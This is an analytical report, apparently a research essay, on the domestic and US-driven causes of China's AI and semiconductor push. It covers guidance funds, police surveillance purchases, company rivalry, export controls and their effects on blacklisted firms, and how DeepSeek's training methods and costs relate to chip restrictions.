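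State funds favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did. AI firms received 23 per cent of the money from government funds and 21 per cent from private ones. But state funds spread their investments further into poor provinces and were willing to back companies that had produced less. At the time of investment, the average firm with private backing had produced three times as much software as the average firm with government backing.

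Private investment often followed government investment. Among firms that eventually received both, the government invested first in about 71 per cent of cases. That could mean that governments invest at an earlier stage. However, private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company itself than when government money had arrived through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that investors valued the official endorsement, especially of companies with a thin record. They found that government-backed firms' software output grew quickly, but do not claim that the returns justified the cost.

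The timing suggests that American pressure did not start this system. Local governments and other authorities set up an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018, mostly before the ZTE and Huawei restrictions. From 2019, as the restrictions multiplied, the average fell to 115. The economists attribute the fall to slower growth and stricter rules on the funds. The number of new funds is only a rough guide to effort, though, because the amount government funds invested in AI had risen steadily since 2015.

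### Slower growth and an older workforce

China's leaders also need a new source of growth. Kong and Li (2026) describe in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* how planners have come to treat AI as a driver of "new quality productive forces", Xi's phrase for growth that comes from advanced technology instead of construction and cheap labour. The AI+ initiative, a national programme to spread AI through the economy, puts this idea into practice.

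China's working-age population has been shrinking since the early 2010s, which makes labour scarcer and machines more attractive. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Demographics and Automation* (2022) that countries that aged faster adopted more industrial robots because they ran short of middle-aged workers for manual production jobs. The same pressure should lead Chinese factories to automate whatever the United States does.

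The labour-shortage argument for AI applies less well to offices. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) puts youth unemployment at more than 17 per cent, so China can be short of factory workers while many young people, including graduates, have no job. Software that replaces junior office staff might make companies more productive, but it would add to youth unemployment, which worries the government.

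The property slump also has mixed effects. Many local governments relied on property for growth and now have more reason to look for another industry, but they also have less to spend. Their income from land sales, which is one source of money for guidance funds, fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to about 4.9 trillion in 2024. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes "cash-strapped local governments" joining the AI drive anyway.

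### Police demand for surveillance

Chinese police forces were large buyers of AI before chatbots existed. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether police bought it to control unrest and how their purchases affected the companies that supplied it. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

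Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, but the results were similar when the analysis used only the unrest that local weather would predict. Weather affects whether people gather in the streets but should have little other effect on what the police buy.

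The technology also seems to have helped curb unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

The suppliers benefited as well. Within two years of its first police contract from an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the firm became about three times as likely to start exporting. The economists found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

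Data may be part of the explanation. A company that analyses street video for the police can train algorithms on it, then use them in products for shops. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared contracts from areas with many surveillance cameras to contracts from areas with few, to try to separate this benefit from the money and political connections that any police contract brings. The contracts that came with more data led firms to release about two more commercial products over three years.

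Cheng (2025) finds that the Chinese state faces legal and institutional limits on sharing data with companies, and that AI firms often have reasons to use data from other sources.

The studies count new products, most of which were small improvements, and infer the political motive for a contract from its timing. Beraja and colleagues also say they are not claiming that China's AI innovation rests mainly on repression. Their findings are good evidence of demand for AI that has little to do with the United States, but they concern facial recognition, and street video is of little use for training a model to write code. Government purchases of AI of every kind were also fairly small, at about $5.6 billion a year.

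### Rivalry between companies

State support has helped, but RAND attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to innovation at private technology companies, which compete hard with one another. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by a hedge fund, released a model at a very low price. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then undercut most of the market. Within days Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent, and the search company Baidu made two of its models free.

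China's cloud, shopping and search companies could not safely stay out of AI. A cloud company with a weak model may lose business customers to one with a better model, and a shopping or search company may lose users if people begin to buy things and find information through a rival's chatbot. The competition extends to devices. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, ByteDance has launched a phone with ZTE whose assistant can operate apps by itself, while Alibaba has built similar abilities into its consumer services.

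In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which it said was more than it had spent in the previous ten. That comes to about $17 billion a year, three times the estimate for all government purchases of AI.

Several things could have prompted Alibaba's plan. DeepSeek had just shown how quickly a Chinese rival could attract users, demand for Alibaba's cloud services was growing, and Xi had met leading entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, a week earlier. American companies were also spending heavily, though trying to match their commercial products would still be part of the baseline drive. The plan does not show how much Alibaba will spend on training its best models, because the same data centres also run models for customers.

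### What holds investment back

Private investors have been much less enthusiastic than officials. In 2017 Chinese companies received 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups, up from 11 per cent the year before. Carnegie Endowment (2025) uses the name "Go-Go Era" for the period that followed. But by early 2025 venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year, and in the second quarter it was only $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade according to Singer. He blames slow growth, unpredictable regulation and geopolitical tension.

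Some of this caution results from US policy. Since January 2025, American rules have prohibited some US investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. US pressure can therefore reduce AI investment in China while giving the Chinese government more reason to invest.

The shortage of capital may have eased since then. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Triolo points to stock-market listings by several Chinese chip designers and by the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax.

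Bank lending is changing too. State banks have usually preferred borrowers with land, buildings or government backing, and an AI start-up has few assets that a bank could sell if the company failed. But by March 2026, according to Triolo, some large banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 per cent. Banks may still be wary of start-ups without collateral, but their policy as a whole is no longer so cautious.

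Adopting AI also takes longer than adopting earlier digital services. Mobile payments and food delivery already worked when Chinese companies began to spread them in the mid-2010s, so investors mostly had to pay for growth. A hospital may need months or years to fit an AI system to its procedures. Singer doubts that impatient investors and indebted local governments will pay for all of that work. The Jamestown Foundation reports similar warnings from experts, who regard many current projects as superficial.

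Local competition has also produced waste. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst who contributed to DigiChina's forum, says that local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. A Chinese state think tank puts the country's cloud utilization at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Schaefer attributes the gap to state bodies' habit of running their own equipment instead of renting space from large cloud companies. The Chinese figure does not mean that 72 per cent of the country's servers are idle.

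Xi himself has criticized the duplication. In July 2025 he named AI, computing power and new energy vehicles as fashionable choices and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" Early in 2026 he warned provincial governments against reckless spending and told officials to adapt AI to local conditions, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI can change the human* (2026). At the same meeting he called for a national effort to overcome technological bottlenecks, so his objection was to duplication rather than to AI itself. Local officials have gone further than the centre wanted, which suggests that a good deal of their spending comes from their own incentives.

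### Many small projects and a few large models

These incentives are well suited to spreading AI through the economy. A mayor can open a factory full of robots or a traffic-control centre within a few years, and a police force can install cameras even sooner. Hangzhou's subsidies also favour applications. The city pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product that can be used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

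The vouchers are far too small to pay for training a frontier model, which requires thousands of advanced chips working together, often for months. The resulting model may be out of date within a year. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was famously cheap, but DeepSeek estimated that its final training run still cost about $5.6 million in rented computing, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. A typical voucher would have paid for about 3 per cent of that run, and Hangzhou's largest for about a fifth.

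Competition between provinces may even make frontier training harder. Small data centres across the country buy chips from the same limited supply, and RAND describes the allocation of AI chips among Chinese companies as inefficient. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou's total AI computing capacity is equivalent to about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a substantial number, but spread over many sites. A company training one very large model would get more from fewer chips in one place.

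Private companies and their investors are the main domestic source of money for large training runs. Commercial rivalry gives the companies a reason to keep up with the best models, and some founders also want to reach AGI. But the companies also have to earn money from what they build, and a price war makes that difficult. MERICS notes that many Chinese AI companies are struggling to make a profit.

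Limited resources also partly explain why China has so few very large training runs. Brookings attributes the emphasis on efficiency and applications to US chip controls and smaller budgets as well as to government policy, so a company that focuses on phone assistants might train a larger model if it could get the chips.

### Using the American threat to win support

Domestic and foreign causes also affect each other. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that the central government presents AI as a matter of national security to mobilize local governments, companies, scholars and the public. This presentation is persuasive because of old fears of technological weakness, the need to protect the regime, and rivalry with other great powers.

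Anyone who wants public money can cite the American threat. A chip company can present its subsidy as protection against American sanctions, and a provincial governor can present a data centre as a contribution to national strength. If the applicants would have asked for the money anyway, such statements make Chinese investment look more like a reaction to the United States than it is. But the ministry may still approve the money because of the threat, and the applicants would have a weaker case if the threat receded.

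The city of Beijing's computing vouchers reflect both motives. The city refunds 30 per cent of the cost when a company uses foreign computing equipment and 40 per cent when the equipment is Chinese. Competition with other cities is enough to explain the 30 per cent. The extra 10 percentage points encourage companies to replace foreign technology with Chinese technology, an older aim that the US restrictions made more urgent.

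Local competition can also amplify Beijing's reaction to the United States. Suppose that Beijing's own effort is 10 + 0.2U, where U is again the amount of US lead-seeking, and that provinces eager to please double whatever Beijing does. China's total effort is then

C = 2(10 + 0.2U) = 20 + 0.4U

In the invented "mostly reactive China" described earlier, total effort is 100 when U is 200, and half of it comes from provinces pursuing promotion, tax revenue and jobs. Yet 80 of the 100 units would disappear if US lead-seeking fell to zero, because the provinces are copying a priority that Beijing adopted largely in response to the United States. Strong local competition therefore cannot show by itself that China would race anyway, because that depends on why Beijing gives AI priority.

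## How did export controls and blacklists change China's chip effort?

Between 2018 and 2026 the United States went from punishing one Chinese telecoms company to regulating the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. China responded to most of these steps with more support for its own chip industry, orders to buy Chinese products, or trade restrictions of its own. But Chinese officials were already preparing some of these measures before the United States acted, so the timing alone doesn't show that American policy caused them.

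### ZTE, Huawei and SMIC

The Commerce Department imposed its seven-year ban on supplying ZTE in April 2018 because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and agreed to replace its board.

The ban alarmed other Chinese companies, though it had nothing to do with AI. That May, Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said that China was advanced in mobile payments but could not compete without its own phones, microchips and operating systems. Gregory Allen quotes Ma in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, and says that Chinese leaders also saw the case as a turning point. Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote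 the chip industry.

In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of memory chips, began removing American products from its supply chain, although no significant US export controls applied to it at the time. The campaign occupied more than 800 people full-time at YMTC and its suppliers, and YMTC also formed partnerships with Chinese equipment makers. It acted because it feared that Washington would treat it as it had treated ZTE, so this is unusually clear evidence of a Chinese firm reacting to US policy.

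After Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Google stopped providing its services for new Huawei phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, could still manufacture Huawei's designs until 2020, when Washington extended the rules to foreign factories that use American equipment and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Until then, Huawei had been doing well in AI chips. Allen notes that its 7-nanometre Ascend 910 came out in mid-2019, before Nvidia sold a 7-nanometre AI chip.

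Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and in August 2023 released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. Huawei now also coordinates a network of Chinese chip factories and equipment makers, according to Kyle Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow who testified to a House committee that April.

In April 2018 SMIC reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, from the Dutch company ASML. Under American pressure, the Dutch government never allowed the delivery. In December 2020 the United States added SMIC to the Entity List and said it would normally refuse licences for equipment needed only for chips of 10 nanometres and below. SMIC could still equip factories for older kinds of chip, and it announced large new ones. It made its 7-nanometre chips with older machines.

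### The rules on AI chips

The controls of 7 October 2022 covered China as a whole. They restricted exports of the fastest AI chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory company Micron, and in August it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

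Nvidia designed the H800 for China. It calculated about as fast as the restricted H100 in most AI work but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept it within the limits. New American rules on 17 October 2023 covered such chips too by regulating "performance density", roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size, instead of the speed of its connections. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the rules also covered more chipmaking equipment, put 13 more organisations on the Entity List and extended licensing to 43 countries to catch indirect shipments. Three days after the rules were announced, China said it would require licences to export some kinds of graphite, and in May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund.

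On 2 December 2024 the United States blacklisted 140 more companies, 136 of them Chinese, and restricted more equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI processors with data. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and four Chinese industry associations warned their members that American chips were no longer safe to rely on. Several Chinese chip suppliers said the rules would have little effect on them, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New US Export Curbs* (2024). They had reason to reassure investors, but many had also spent years looking for domestic suppliers.

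In September 2025 Washington extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms. China responded with much wider controls on rare earths. After trade talks, Washington suspended its rule for a year in November (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), and China suspended its new controls too.

The next major step, on 16 November 2026, was a US rule restricting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. American officials had previously advised that a data centre could sell such access without a licence because it shipped nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres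 that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The limit is low, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times as many. The rule also applies to chips that a data centre installed before it had Chinese customers. The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days after that, Xi and Trump held a friendly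 meeting in Shenzhen.

### Did the chip funds grow because of the controls?

The growth of China's national chip funds looks like strong evidence that it was reacting to the controls:

| Fund | Set up | Capital | Share of that year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 139 billion yuan | about 0.22% |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan | about 0.21% |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | about 0.25% |

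The third fund was about two and a half times as large as the first, but the Chinese economy had more than doubled in the meantime. Relative to GDP, the second fund was no larger than the first, and the third was less than a fifth larger.

The timing is ambiguous too. The funds came about five years apart, and the first had a five-year investment period, so a second was due in 2019 anyway. On 1 March 2018, six weeks before the ZTE ban, Bloomberg reported that the government was trying to raise up to 200 billion yuan for the second fund, almost exactly the amount it eventually raised. The ZTE and Huawei cases may have made investors more willing to contribute, but they cannot explain the original target.

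The third fund is better evidence of a reaction. The six largest state banks invested for the first time and supplied about a third of the money. China had weak growth and indebted local governments in 2024, so finding this much money for chips was a bigger commitment than it would have been in 2014. Local funds, tax breaks and cheap loans also support the industry, but nobody outside the Chinese government has a complete account of them.

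### Orders to buy Chinese

Procurement rules changed more sharply than the size of the funds. In 2019 the Communist Party's Central Office told government bodies to replace foreign computer equipment and software within three years. The order, known as the "3-5-2" policy, required them to replace 30 per cent in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. Allen says it also covered many state-owned companies. The Snowden disclosures had already given Beijing a reason to distrust foreign equipment, but Beijing set this deadline only after the ZTE ban.

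Private companies continued to prefer Nvidia even after Made in China 2025 began in 2015 and the 3-5-2 order followed in 2019. Chan puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 90 per cent or more before 2023. By 2025 Chinese designers had 41 per cent of the market, and Huawei had about half of that.

Part of this shift did not require anyone's preferences to change. If the United States stops Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, Chinese companies' share of the market there will rise even if they produce no more than before. A company that buys Huawei's Ascend because it cannot get an Nvidia H100 is adjusting to a shortage, but once it rewrites its software for the Ascend, it has less reason to return to Nvidia. Chinese AI laboratories have begun to do this, working with Huawei and another chip designer, Cambricon, to fit models and chips to each other. Huawei has also made its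 newer chips more compatible with programs written for Nvidia's.

Beijing has since made it harder for Chinese companies to return to foreign suppliers. In late 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that chipmakers had to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. These orders rule out products that American law would still let Chinese companies buy.

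The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. In its proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, the Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of technologies, with integrated circuits first. Chan interprets this as an effort to break through US-led controls. That is probably right about chips, but the proposals did not name the United States, and the list also included machine tools, scientific instruments and biomanufacturing. China had wanted to make such things itself since at least 2006, though with less urgency.

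### What happened to the companies Washington listed?

Before 2018 the United States never added more than 25 Chinese companies to the Entity List in a year. Since then it has added an average of about 140 a year, including 308 in 2024. Economists have compared these companies with similar unlisted ones, before and after listing, so that a recession or boom affecting both groups does not distort the result.

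Chinese companies shrank after the United States blacklisted them. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 blacklisted companies with companies in the same industries that were not blacklisted, between 2012 and 2024. On average, blacklisting reduced revenue by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. Revenue fell by 35 per cent in the first year and further after that, and it fell soonest among electronics and computer firms. Blacklisting had no clear effect on measures of solvency, so most of the companies seem to have shrunk without coming close to bankruptcy.

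These figures do not describe China's leading chip companies. The average listed company in the sample had about 640 employees and revenue of about 700 million yuan ($100 million), a tiny fraction of Huawei's. The sample also covers many industries besides chips and leaves out companies that stopped publishing accounts soon after listing, some of which may have failed.

Listing may have spurred companies to spend more on research even as their sales fell, but studies disagree on whether it did. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed and unlisted companies from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending, either in total or relative to company size. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that research intensity rose 16.58 per cent in the year after listing, partly because of government subsidies, but with little or even a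 negative effect on what the research produced. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, reports increases in both research spending and patents.

Some of the disagreement may come from how research effort is measured. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue. If a company's revenue falls by 35 per cent and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises by 54 per cent. A 16.58 per cent rise in intensity could therefore occur even if the research budget shrank.

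*Technological Decoupling*, a 2024 study by Cao, de Nicola and other World Bank economists, compared blacklisted companies with other companies that had similar patent records. Blacklisting reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent when patents are weighted by how often later patents cited them, a measure of quality. Companies that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. Chinese companies in fields that supplied technology to the blacklisted companies' fields filed slightly more patents, which suggests that blacklisting can shift business and research towards domestic suppliers. The data end before the October 2022 export controls.

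An older American rule, from 2007, had a much larger effect on research. It restricted sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 before the rule took effect. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with others that had imported only the 18 exempted ones. Relative to the second group, the first group's research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and its patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The first group's Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies.

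This comparison is more convincing than most Entity List studies because both groups bought products that Washington had considered restricting. It isn't perfect, since officials exempted products partly because they had less military use. The 2007 rule left companies free to buy almost everything else, including the tools they needed to develop substitutes, while a company on the Entity List may lose its American components, software and research partners all at once. That may be why the narrower rule led to more patents while listing, in the World Bank study, led to fewer.

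### What China can make

Chinese chip output is growing quickly from a low base. Chan cites plans for Huawei to produce 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and for Cambricon to deliver 500,000 AI chips. By Huawei's own specifications, the 950PR does the low-precision arithmetic that AI models often use about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. On this measure, the 750,000 chips would equal about 375,000 H100s, less than twice the number of chips in the largest American cluster in March 2025. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for running models and designed a different version for training them.

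Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting hundreds or thousands of them in one system. The best of these systems are powerful. They use more electricity than their American equivalents, but China can supply electricity more easily than it can supply chips.

Some of Huawei's recent chips contained foreign-made silicon. A 2025 CSIS paper estimated that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of the chips, for companies that passed them on to Huawei. The November 2026 rule also tightens the checks that foreign chip factories must make on who designs the chips they manufacture.

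The main bottleneck is manufacturing. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print a single layer of an advanced chip in several steps with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) equipment. Each extra step takes time and adds a chance of error, so SMIC produces fewer working chips at a higher cost. Chan cites a report that Chinese factories aim to raise advanced chip output fivefold within one or two years. SMIC is testing a Chinese DUV machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but it is probably years away from commercial use.

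Chinese executives have complained about the shortage. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that the bans on advanced chips were the problem and that money never had been. He has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources the "most severe problem" in May 2025. Executives may exaggerate the shortage to excuse weaker products, but admitting it does not help them attract customers, and their account fits the production figures.

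Money is a problem for other companies, though. Chan compares Alibaba's three-year budget of about $53 billion with the roughly $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Even if Chinese companies could buy any chip they liked, they could not afford nearly as many as the American companies could.

### Would the largest cluster have been in China?

Allen, speaking for himself and not for CSIS, told the senators that without the Biden administration's controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips would possibly, "perhaps even likely", have been in China. He says computing resources are almost certainly the largest American advantage. China can build power stations faster than the United States, which supports his argument.

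The cost is a reason to doubt that China would have built a million-chip cluster without the controls. Allen puts the price of leading AI chips at $25,000 to $60,000 each, so a million would cost $25 billion to $60 billion, before buildings and power. Alibaba's entire three-year budget is in the same range. The government could have paid for a cluster of this size, or pressed several companies to build one together, but China's officials have mostly supported many smaller data centres. Without the controls, Chinese companies would more plausibly have had several clusters of 100,000 or more of Nvidia's best chips. That would still have narrowed the American lead considerably.

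### Trying harder with less

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment affect Chinese chipmakers differently. When Washington blocks Nvidia's sales, Huawei and Cambricon gain customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips. The new orders pay for research, and the customers report faults that the designers can fix. But when Washington also blocks equipment, SMIC cannot make enough of their chips to fill the orders. Together, the controls give Chinese companies a strong motive to replace American technology but leave them with fewer chips in the meantime.

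The same thing happened one step further back in the supply chain. YMTC's campaign brought new business to Chinese equipment makers, but later US rules cut them off from American components and expertise. In December 2022 the United States put YMTC itself on the Entity List. The controls set YMTC back even though it had spent three years preparing for them.

The two effects also work at different speeds. Losing chips affects a laboratory within months, while a new factory takes years to build and a new lithography machine may take a decade to develop. Chan thinks the controls that have slowed Chinese AI so far may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

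Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want domestic equipment more, but denies that they will necessarily get it sooner as a result. He cites a 2024 forecast by the investment research firm Bernstein Research that China would beat its Made in China 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. The difficulty of each technology predicted progress better than the strictness of the controls did. China also came to dominate solar panels, and became highly competitive in electric cars, without American export controls to spur it.

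He goes further, saying that no change in American policy would persuade China to stop replacing American chipmaking equipment. He compares this to the United States offering to sell China nuclear submarines, which he says China would buy and copy while still building its own. This is plausible for the Chinese state, which was planning a domestic chip industry before the controls, but less so for private companies, which were content to depend on an American supplier until Washington made that dangerous. They bought Nvidia's chips for years while Huawei's were available.

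### Chips are not AGI

There is good evidence that American pressure strengthened China's drive for its own chips. People often cite it as evidence that China is racing harder towards AGI, which is a different claim. Chan compares China's chip programme to the Manhattan Project, but in the same testimony he says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI.

Most of the chip effort has little to do with training frontier models. YMTC makes memory for phones and computers. SMIC's new factories mainly make older types of chips for cars, appliances and industrial machinery, and Allen thinks China would probably have expanded this production whatever the United States did. Even the scarce 7-nanometre lines make processors for Huawei's phones as well as for AI. A government that put AGI first would probably reserve those lines for AI chips and send them to a few large clusters.

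YMTC and a ministry that feared another ZTE would have had the same reason to replace American suppliers even if nobody had ever thought of AGI. The controls may also have convinced some Chinese officials that frontier AI matters more than they had thought, since Washington was willing to give up so much trade to keep it from them. But chip funds, procurement orders and patent counts cannot show whether that happened, because they measure how much China wants to avoid depending on American suppliers.

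But if Chinese leaders did decide in 2030 to train the largest possible model, a domestic industry would give them chips that Washington could not withhold.

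## Did chip shortages make Chinese AI more efficient?

DeepSeek is the usual example for the claim that export controls backfired. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that matched leading American models such as GPT-4o on many tests, and said the final training run cost about $5.6 million. Many commentators concluded that the chip shortage had forced Chinese engineers to invent methods that brought them closer to the frontier. DeepSeek publishes unusually detailed papers, so outsiders can check which of its methods were related to the controls.

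### How the methods save compute and memory

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes each one using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters among many small networks, called experts, and picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. In most layers, each token goes to 8 experts out of 256, plus one that handles every token. V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024, has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token.

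In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta.

Compressed attention saves memory. As a model writes, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a token. In a long conversation, these lists can fill a chip's memory. From V2 onwards, DeepSeek's models instead store one short summary per token and reconstruct the lists from it. V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token and Llama 405B needs 516, so a 100,000-token document takes about 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama 405B.

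Most laboratories trained their models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers halves the memory they take and in theory doubles the speed, but rounding errors can ruin training. Extreme values are the main danger, because a scale wide enough to include them is too coarse for ordinary values. To use 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek scaled them in small groups, so that an extreme value could reduce precision only within its own group. It also added up partial results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit version's.

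DeepSeek also wrote its own communication code. It spread V3's experts over many chips, so tokens had to travel to the chips that held their experts and back. Without special measures, the chips would have spent about as long on this traffic as on calculation. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, moves one batch of data while the chips work on another. Low-level code reserves 20 of each chip's processing units for the traffic.

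### Which methods answered the chip rules?

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, Nvidia's export version of the H100. Zhao and colleagues give the speed of the links between H800s in the same machine as 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900 on the H100. Only some of DeepSeek's methods deal with this problem:

| Method | What it saves | Did it answer the H800's slower links? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | No, it adds traffic between chips |
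| Compressed attention | Memory, mainly when running the model | No |
| 8-bit training | Calculation and memory | Partly, by halving some of the traffic |
| Sending each token to at most four machines | Traffic between machines | Only indirectly |
| DualPipe and custom communication code | Time spent waiting for data | Yes, though it would also help on H100s |
| Not splitting single calculations across chips | Traffic within a machine | Yes |

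The four-machine limit, which Zhao and colleagues present as a response to the H800's constraints, reduces traffic on the cables between machines, which the export controls had not slowed. A laboratory with H100s would have had the same cables and even faster links inside each machine, so it would have had at least as much reason to send a token to each machine only once and pass it between the chips inside.

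The controls also limited how many chips DeepSeek had. Its network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". A company with too few chips has a reason to adopt any method that saves compute, including mixture of experts and 8-bit training. The shortage may therefore have encouraged methods unrelated to slow links.

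### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's figure comes from multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rent:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (final tuning) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main stage would take about 54 days with 2,048 chips. The total leaves out salaries and the price of the chips, as well as earlier research and trial runs. At $25,000 each, the bottom of Allen's range for leading AI chips, 2,048 chips would cost about $51 million.

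The number of hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million hours, close to the reported figure. It concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the known relationship between model size, data and compute.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, about eleven times as many as V3, on better chips. The comparison makes DeepSeek look more exceptional than it was, because Meta had chosen a dense design when designs that needed less computing were already available.

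R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, cost little more to train once V3 existed. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3 using only reinforcement learning. The model was rewarded for correct answers in the right format, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches without being shown examples. DeepSeek then added some worked examples when training R1 to make its reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the training of both versions at about 147,000 hours on H800s, or $294,000 at the same hourly rental rate.

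### What DeepSeek's founder said

Liang complained in a July 2024 interview that chip bans, not money, were DeepSeek's problem. This is good evidence that the controls limited what DeepSeek could do, but he did not describe them as the source of its ideas. In the translation on MR Online, he says that DeepSeek started that year's price war "by accident" and never meant to be a disruptor. He says its costs fell while it was exploring new model designs, which it did because its goal was AGI and it had to get stronger models out of limited resources.

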